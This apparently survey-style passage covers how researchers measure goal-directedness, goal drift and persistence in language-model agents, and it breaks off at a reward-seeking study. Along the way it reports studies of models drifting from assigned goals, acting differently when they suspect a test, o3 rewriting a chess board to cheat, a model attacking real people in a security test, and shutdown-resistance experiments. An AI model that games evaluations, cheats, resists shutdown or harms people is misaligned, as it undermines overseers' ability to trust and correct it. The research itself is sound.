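An experimenter needs a behavioural score to check observers' predictions. The proposal above used the simplest one, the share of restarted runs in which the assistant carries on. That share works well for comparing two styles of the same assistant but is harder to interpret across different models. One model may carry on in 18 of 20 runs because it keeps finding new ways to repair the program, and another may do so because it repeats the same failing command until its time runs out. A third may stop early only because it has tried everything it knows. Several research groups have developed measures that separate some of these cases.

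### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalizes Dennett's intentional stance. It treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a goal. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares the accuracy of those predictions with the accuracy of predictions that assume the system chooses at random.

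Their running example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The experimenter assigns a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Real agents make mistakes, so the measure needs a model of imperfect pursuit. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it (entropy is a measure of randomness). This way they assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. In a single decision, the model gives an option *d* with utility *U*(*d*) the probability

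*π*(*d*) = *e*<sup>*βU*(*d*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*d′*</sub> *e*<sup>*βU*(*d′*)</sup>

where the sum runs over all the options. When *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random. As *β* grows, it takes the best option more and more reliably. The experimenter finds the *β* that best predicts the agent's actual choices. For a decision between *n* options, the score is then

MEG = average of ln *π*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)

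If an agent takes the better of two options 90% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that option a probability of 0.9, which happens when *β* is about 1.10. The model's average log probability for the agent's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An agent that chose correctly 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that always chose correctly would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

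An agent that took the *worse* option 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because failing that reliably is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can give such an agent a negative score instead, which would make sense for an assistant that reliably broke programs. Scores also add up over decisions, so ten choices like the one above would give 3.7 nats. Two assistants' scores are therefore comparable only if both faced the same decisions.

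Easy goals produce low goal-directedness scores. MacDermott and colleagues placed simulated agents on a small grid beside a cliff and widened the target area from one square to four. The agents always behaved optimally, but their scores for reaching the target fell as it grew. Reaching a target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it when many ways of behaving would get there. For the same reason, a repair that almost any edit would achieve would be a poor test of an assistant's goal-directedness.

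MacDermott and colleagues warn against applying the measure to the text a language model produces. If a system always responds to a situation in the same way, some utility function gives exactly those responses the highest value, so the system looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. By this standard, a model that ended every reply with "I'll keep trying" would be pursuing the goal of writing that sentence. The experimenter should instead choose an effect that the text may or may not have, such as making the tests pass. In a study of agency cues, this choice also keeps the cue out of the behavioural score.

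The experimenter must also supply the goal, or search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. Some philosophers object to all such measures because, they argue, no fact determines which goal a system has. Computing the score also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, which MacDermott and colleagues did only on small grids.

For comparisons between models, a bigger difficulty is that the score can mix effort with skill. A mouse with a blocked nose might try hard and still find the cheese only 60% of the time. If the experimenter assumes that the mouse can smell normally, it scores 0.02. Modelling its weakened sense of smell correctly would fix this, but experimenters seldom know a language model's limits that precisely.

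### Performance relative to ability

A later measure estimates those limits by testing the model's skills separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>)

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result on a task, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of random choices, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is the average result the model would get if it fully used its skills. *R*<sub>full</sub> is the hardest to find because nobody can observe it directly.

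In Everitt and colleagues' simplest task, a model is given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Measuring carefully therefore means taking several readings and averaging them. The researchers calculate the score in four steps.

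1. They give the model only the job of estimating one block's height, and record its errors.
2. They take the true heights of a set of blocks from the full task and add to each an error drawn at random from those in step 1. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and record the true height of that tower. The average over 10,000 such simulations is *R*<sub>full</sub>.
3. They simulate towers of two randomly chosen blocks, which gives *R*<sub>random</sub>.
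4. They compare both figures with the towers that the model actually built.

Suppose random play yields towers averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's skills would yield 17.5 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6, so the model achieved 60% of the improvement that its measuring skill allowed. A second model might measure so poorly that it could average only 16.5 cm at best. If its towers did average 16.5 cm, it would score 1, because it did as well as its skill allowed.

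The other three tasks require two towers of roughly equal height. In one, the model is given the heights and only has to name a good arrangement, which tests how much effort it puts into reasoning. In another, it must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appear in the updates it receives. The last task combines everything, including the noisy measurements. For each task, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, such as listing possible arrangements or building a specified one.

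They tested eight models, all now old, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most models did not make full use of their skills, even with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They too seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had a different problem: they built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

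A long task might lower a model's performance just by filling its context, the text it takes into account when it responds. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. The ranking of models was also roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about a model.

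The measure still assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than into large ones. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, *R*<sub>full</sub> will be too low and the model's score too high. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They rarely had to do this for the larger models, but those runs could be the most informative ones in a study of persistence.

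The formula also leaves out setbacks, since a model can score 1 without having to recover from a failure. In a separate test of recovery, models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Their final tower heights largely matched the main ranking, except among the Gemini models. The test is close to the obstruction item proposed for raters, but a model may stop after a collapse because it predicts that the next tower will fall too. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by making it clear that the obstacle can be overcome.

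Finally, Everitt and colleagues added encouragement or discouragement to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved the model's towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its skills allowed. A prompt that asks for an enthusiastic persona could have the same effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a grid-world study that also examines models' internal activations, also tests ability separately because repeated failure may reflect a lack of skill.

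### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent that uses its skills fully in a short task may still drift from its goal in a long one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as hard to detect and correct in real time because each step away from the goal can look reasonable. Experimenters make drift easier to see by giving the agent two goals that call for opposite actions.

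Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how persistently a model pursues a goal using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over a series of simulated quarters, the agent bought and sold stocks, some of which suited one goal and some the other. Meanwhile, it received news stories and emails that favoured the goal it had not been given, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns. None directly told it to change its goal.

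The main drift score is the share of its available money that an agent puts into suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it puts in with the pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that is bad at identifying suitable stocks will do badly in both conditions, so its lack of skill does not count as drift.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The difference may reflect the models' existing preferences or just the wording of the messages pressuring them to abandon the goal. Adding that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.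 The messages were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train assistants to have. Such pressure could therefore affect a preference-tuned model more than a base model, even if the two were otherwise equally persistent.

In another condition, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Most of the agents drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the right purchases after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though in the hardest condition it failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

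That failure was part of a pattern. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured how much of the portfolio remained in stocks that the agent should have sold, and it was consistently higher than the score for new purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely suitable stocks while holding on to unsuitable ones. Someone who read only its latest purchases would have thought it faithful to its goal. (The goals that agents stated at the end of a run largely agreed with their drift scores.)

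To find out why drift grew with time, Arike and colleagues altered the agents' histories. They first replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random strings in the history and was generally worst in the agents that had drifted most before. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

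A follow-up with newer models supports this account. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same investment fund to test models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio as it stood each quarter, so an agent could recover. For a fully invested agent, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models stayed at or near zero.

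Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more quarters with the same assigned goal and under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now continued the drift. Models that write out their reasoning before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited history also contained a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 still recovered consistently. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks.

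The initial result therefore overestimated how well these models would keep to a goal in other circumstances. The inherited history is also realistic, since one agent may take over a half-finished job from another. The effect was smaller in a second simulation, where agents prioritized emergency room patients and most models recovered from an inherited history. That task involved simpler decisions, and the difference could also reflect the models' views about their assigned goal, which was to put insured patients first. In the investment fund simulation, all the models that took over under pressure continued the same run by GPT-4o mini. Histories from several runs would show whether that one was unusual.

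Some failures are collapses rather than gradual drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, which tests models on running a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear relation to how full the context was. An average over runs would hide them, so a study should report how scores vary between runs as well as their mean.

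*The Horizon Gap* also links drift to context compaction, in which software condenses an agent's history to save space. This can erase material without anyone noticing, and an agent may stop pursuing a goal simply because it no longer has its instructions. Experimenters should save the exact text the model received at each step so they can tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or had lost it.

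### Behaviour that only looks like persistence

Counting attempts makes a model stuck in a loop look determined. Language models sometimes repeat an output because it already fills their context. Everitt and colleagues had this problem when they tried the number of measurements as an alternative score. Weaker models sometimes measured the same block over and over, so the researchers reported medians to limit the influence of those runs. They acknowledge that the count still does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

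Repeating an action can help when a measurement is noisy or a server is temporarily busy, but sending an unchanged command to a program that always fails in the same way achieves nothing. For repair tasks, a scorer could count an attempt only if it differs from earlier ones in a way that responds to the latest error message. A model would then get credit for one attempt if it ran the same command 12 times, and for four if it tried four different repairs.

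*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) offers a stricter test, which gives an agent several tools that do the same job and then silently changes which of them work. An agent that pursues the outcome should switch to a working tool, while an agent that repeats itself will keep calling the broken one. The idea comes from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

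Copying earlier answers is harder to spot than a loop because each copied answer may be correct. An agent that buys low-emission stocks in the first quarter can keep its drift score at zero by repeating the purchase in every later quarter. Arike and colleagues suggest that such copying helps explain why agents held out well against pressure alone but drifted when they had to change course. A record of 30 suitable purchases may therefore be much weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it seems.

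Menon and colleagues ran an experiment that can show when an agent is copying its earlier actions. Each agent maximised profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions but left the agent's history in place. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without this reasoning consistently carried on as before.

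Yet these last two models had shown essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, so that test alone would have made them look as persistent as GPT-5.1. Copying is one explanation for the difference. Another is that the models, which were not told about the edit, gave more weight to 15 quarters of consistent behaviour than to a prompt that conflicted with it. The incoming messages after the switch also contained arguments for profit, by then the old goal. Running the reversal without those messages would show how much they contributed.

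People also stick with goals for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts a game in which players choose a crab, an octopus or a fish and try to fill a net with that animal. Another animal may become the better choice as the game goes on, but human players often stay with their first choice well past that point. Most of the language models tested differed from the human average. A high persistence score in this game is a sign of inertia, so a good measure should reward an agent for continuing only when doing so still serves its goal.

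Retry counts can understate a highly capable assistant's persistence, because an assistant that rarely fails has few chances to retry. On a harder task, they can overstate it, since the assistant may make ten attempts where a weaker one makes two simply because it can think of more things to try. To make the retry rate a better measure of goal pursuit, experimenters can choose tasks for each model so that first attempts fail about equally often across models, and check separately that each model can carry out every step of the solution. They should then compare attempts only where a model had a workable next step available.

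### Changing the value of the outcome

Psychologists who study animals have a more direct way to separate habit from goal pursuit. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because pressing has become automatic in that cage. Its behaviour looks the same in either case while the food remains desirable. In the 1980s, Adams, Dickinson and others began to use *outcome devaluation* to separate the two, making the food less valuable and then testing whether the animal still worked for it. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of research on how rats learn mazes, describes the common version, in which the experimenter pairs the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat later stops, and a habit if it continues.

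A gentler version relies on the animal being full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. They could drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes before one test, and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour that the lever used to deliver. The mice drank before both tests, so a full stomach can't explain the difference.

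During the tests, pressing the lever produced nothing. This is essential because if the drink still came, a mouse could start pressing out of habit, find the drink unappealing and learn during the test to press less. Without the drink, to press less the mouse has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever produces this drink and that it no longer wants this drink.

With two levers and two rewards, researchers can summarise the result in a single number. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, a study of rats, uses the index

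(*V* − *D*) / (*V* + *D*)

where *V* is the number of presses on the lever for the reward that is still valuable and *D* is the number on the lever for the devalued one. A rat that presses 60 times on the first and 20 times on the second scores 0.5. A rat that presses both equally scores 0, however energetic it is. Sheer activity therefore earns nothing, which is the main advantage of the index over a count of attempts.

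The amount of training affects the result. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of learning and planning, animals tend to pass the test after moderate training and fail it after extensive training. But *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats also failed after only two or eight sessions, passed after 16, and failed again after 31. Early on, they pressed an unfamiliar lever about as readily as the one they had trained on, so they had probably not yet formed a habit. A failure therefore does not by itself show that behaviour has become automatic, because the animal may not have learned which action produces which outcome.

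Passing a devaluation test also doesn't by itself show that an animal plans. *Predictive representations* points out that the animal could store a prediction of what each action leads to and attach a new value to it, without working through the consequences step by step. This is a minor problem for a study of goal-directedness as defined here, because the definition concerns whether behaviour serves an outcome, not how much planning produces it.

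No published study appears to have run a full devaluation test on a language model, but several come close. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) comes closest. It first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people or adopting different policies. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking, which predicted further choices with 94% average accuracy. The models then entered an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For their entries, they wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts.

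The models did not write better when the sponsor offered an outcome they ranked highly, which they should have done if they were working towards those outcomes. Language-model judges that did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

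When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and asked for excellent work, the resulting entry won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell. Outcomes sometimes mattered too, since models wrote worse entries when success would fund something harmful, but the model's own ranking of the outcomes had no detectable effect.

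This resembles devaluation because only the value of the outcome changes. But unlike a rat that has learned what its lever does, the models had never learned by experience that good writing produced the outcome. They may also have been pursuing another goal, such as giving the user a good essay, in which case the sponsor's donation was irrelevant. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore counts against the idea that ranked preferences act as incentives, but not against goal-directedness in general.

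The reversal experiment by Menon and colleagues also changes what an agent should value, but it does so by rewriting the agent's instructions, so an agent that switches may only be following the latest instruction. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have something like good and bad feelings, proposes a different reversal but does not run it. A model would explore a maze while researchers steered its internal activations in a positive direction when it chose a move towards gold and in a negative direction when it chose a move towards mould. Later they would swap the two directions. This would show whether the model can relearn its preferences, but the steering would change the values as the model chose its moves, whereas a devaluation test has to lower an outcome's value separately from the actions that lead to it.

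*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes another classic criterion, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when an action no longer produces its usual result. The set-shifting test applies this criterion to language models by including tools that silently stop working.

In a full devaluation test, an assistant could maintain a program and have the routine jobs of updating the manual and producing a speed report after each change. After a number of changes, it finds a note in the project files showing that the company has withdrawn the manual and nobody will read it again. The note doesn't include an instruction to stop updating it. For the next 12 changes, the tools for both jobs return only "command received", so the assistant gets no new information about either job. If it produces nine speed reports and updates the manual three times, its index is (9 − 3) /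 (9 + 3) = 0.5. In other runs, the note is about the speed report instead, to cancel out any general preference for one job.

The experimenter should also ask a separate copy of the assistant whether anyone still needs the manual. If it cannot infer the answer from the note, a low index means only that the assistant failed to understand. The experimenter could also vary the number of changes before the note, say between 2 and 40. A model that copies its own history should score lower after 40 changes than after 2, much as animals come to depend on habit with long training. The comparison is imperfect because training changes an animal's brain, while a long history changes only the text the model receives. Still, varying the number of changes would measure how far repetition in the context can replace the goal in guiding the model's behavior.

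### Models that suspect a test

All these tests use artificial situations, and models increasingly recognise them as such. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so its score may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Experimenters could look for signs of this in the model's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

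A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has looked for changes caused by this suspicion in its own audits by examining models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped some choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of these changes.

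A model that suspects a test might persist longer to look diligent, or give up early because it assumes nobody needs the program. Menon and colleagues saw some agents remark that they might be in a test. The researchers suggest that such agents may follow the user's latest request to show how adaptable they are, even when it conflicts with the system prompt.

Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test would leave an unrepresentative set of runs, and would still miss models that suspect a test without writing so. What a model writes about its situation also may not explain its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were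 part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Experimenters can estimate how sensitive a model's persistence is to its surroundings by varying how realistic the test looks. They can put the same broken program and missing file into two settings, one an obvious exercise and the other a copy of a real project with its usual clutter of old files and unrelated messages, and compare how often the model retries in each. Clutter can also distract a model, so the experiment needs a separate control for distraction.

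This check is especially important when experimenters compare checkpoints, because training may change how readily a model recognises a test. Suppose a preference-tuned model retries after 70% of failures in the obvious exercise but only 50% in the realistic project, while the checkpoint just before preference tuning retries after 50% in both. An experimenter who used only the obvious exercise would conclude that preference tuning had made the model more persistent, but people using it for real work would see no difference.

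## Establishing which goal a model has, and the objection that no fact settles it

Each of these measures starts from a goal the experimenter chose, such as passing tests, building a tall tower or cutting emissions. A model can score highly on one of them while pursuing a different goal that calls for the same actions. An assistant that repairs a program might be aiming for a working program, passed tests, a satisfied user or a high score from whatever process grades it, and all four goals usually lead to the same edits.

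Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no experiment can settle such questions objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and the formal model rests on assumptions about what counts as an agent and a goal. Another formal model could give a different score, and neither would be the true one. If they are right, experimenters who measure "actual" goal-directedness are also reporting a perception, though with better instruments than other observers have.

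### The mouse without cheese, and other hard cases

Rajcic and Søgaard build their cases from MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random behaves just like one searching as well as possible. The measure gives this mouse a score of 0, which seems right. But 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

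A stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move raises the same difficulty, as does a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it whichever way the mouse turns. Whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome depends on how the experimenter describes the situation.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the capability-conditioned measure of Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, because it compares a system's results with the best that its own abilities allow. In both cases the best possible result is the same as the random one, and because the measure divides by the difference between them, it gives no score. The same is true of the missing cheese. Having no score is better than a score of 0 here, because the mouse's behavior can't show what its goal is when nothing it does affects the result. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which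 effort changes the result.

The measure does not help decide how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may or may not want cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a goal as a list of conditions, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, and ask how to distinguish it from a goal with one further condition, *p*<sub>*n*+1</sub>. Any behaviour that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one. An experimenter can compute a score for each goal, but cannot tell from two high scores which goal the mouse has. A new test in which the extra condition makes a difference would help, but there is always another condition to add, so testing can rule out many candidate goals but never leave exactly one.

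The last case has two mice, each taking account of what the other will do. If one heads away from the cheese, it could be bluffing or it could have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we need to know what it expects its rival to do, which depends on what the rival expects of it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. Methods for several agents exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

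Conditioning on capability doesn't solve this either, because the best result one mouse can achieve depends on the other's strategy. An experimenter can avoid the problem by scripting the second mouse, which makes it part of the environment. In a study of assistants, the equivalent is a simulated user with fixed rules for replying. The score then applies to that kind of user, and the assistant may behave differently with a more demanding one.

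Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a model would settle which goal it has, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is a weak test of the usual approach, which examines a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) instead of its weights. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute much the same thing.

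### What the intentional stance implies for measurement

The dispute is partly about how to understand Dennett's intentional stance. Many philosophers who follow Dennett are interpretationists. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several interpretations can be equally valid when each predicts well in its own context, and that anyone who accepts this must give up on objective measurement.

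Dennett's position was less sceptical. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the idea, quotes his description of belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that we can discern only from a certain point of view. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are real patterns in how a system is disposed to behave. He compared them to centres of gravity. Claims about where an object's centre of gravity lies are true or false, and engineers rely on them, even though nobody could find that point by cutting the object open. He accepted that no deeper fact would decide between two interpretations that explained a system's whole history equally well, but he thought such a tie very improbable.

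Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply the same predictive criterion to language models and suggest how much indeterminacy to expect. When someone arrives at the office and realises that they have left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on a flat surface somewhere, but they certainly don't believe it is in the office. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether an assistant is trying to get the tests to pass or to make the failure message disappear, if it never meets a case where these differ. It can still be a fact that the assistant is not trying to delete the program.

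Smith and colleagues consider the practical difficulty more serious. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. We can guess that an animal wants food or safety, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and a few words in the prompt can change its apparent beliefs. To identify a goal, experimenters therefore need independent evidence of what the model believes. Alternatively, they can train a known goal into the model.

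### Ruling out duller explanations

Researchers can also misidentify a goal because of flaws in their methods. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But researchers seldom worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

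The psychologist Herb Terrace was at first enthusiastic about ape sign language. But when he recorded his team's sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. A simpler hypothesis, that Nim kept signing until the treat arrived, explained the data.

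Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for similar weaknesses. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, is vague about what would count as evidence, and uses words such as "pretending" where the results do not justify them. In one kind of study, researchers tell a model to solve a series of maths problems and later tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a harmless version of the same conflict, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also give it information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the original result reflects contradictory instructions and is weak evidence of self-preservation.

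They accept some of these findings, such as that OpenAI's model o3 often tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. But they object that the same study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, since an unexpected move may just be a bad one. They also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, whose willingness to lock up dissidents on stage is a poor guide to what the actor would do in real life. An assistant that persists when prompted to play a tireless engineer may likewise stop early without that prompt.

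This criticism is easier to answer than Rajcic and Søgaard's, because better experiments and more careful descriptions are enough to answer it. "The assistant made four more attempts" is a safer record than "the assistant was determined to succeed". Neutral wording is especially important in a study of perceived goals, because raters who read "determined" in their instructions may just repeat the experimenter's opinion.

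### Reading a model's map of its surroundings

Researchers can try to find out what a model believes by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a text version of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square.

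The researchers first checked for habits that could look like goal pursuit. A model that tended to move right, for example, would do well whenever the goal was on the right. They reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changed the length of the best route or the number of obstacles. They found no significant differences in performance, which makes a simple directional habit an unlikely explanation. When they made the grids larger or added walls, the model chose the best move less often.

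The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Working out how much the key contributed to that 75% would also require the share of suboptimal moves that go in the same direction when the key's square is empty.

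The problem of specifying a goal arises here because the model's behaviour fits two descriptions. It may have been trying to reach the goal square and sometimes been distracted by the key, or it may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys. These descriptions predict different behaviour if collecting the key makes the goal square harder to reach or if the same object is given another name. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, but doing so added no steps, so this is little evidence of how much it would give up for a key.

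The probes showed how the model represented the grid. The best probe predicted whether each square held the model, the goal, a wall or open space, and was right about 70% of the time. It often missed walls, but it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on grids where the best probe was 75.7% accurate.

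The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Many failures might therefore have happened because the model was wrong about where things were, even though it was still heading for the goal. A purely behavioural score would have counted these failures as weaker pursuit of the goal.

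However, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grid. A map with random errors would also make some of the model's mistakes look sensible, so a comparison with scrambled maps would be a useful control. The decoded map matched the moves better when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the model and the goal, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to justify.

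Information in the activations may also have no effect on the model's choices. The researchers tested this by replacing some activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probes located the goal square, but this doesn't show that the model wanted to reach it, because a model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its position.

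A second kind of probe came closer to measuring intention by predicting the model's next moves. Applied just after the model had reasoned about the grid, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Applied before the reasoning, it was right only 42% of the time but was better at predicting longer sequences. Even then, it got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low for an experimenter to read off a plan reliably.

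### Changing a belief to separate two goals

Researchers can change one of a model's beliefs, instead of reading them, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to study *reward-seeking*, the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, for instance during reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to satisfy the developers.

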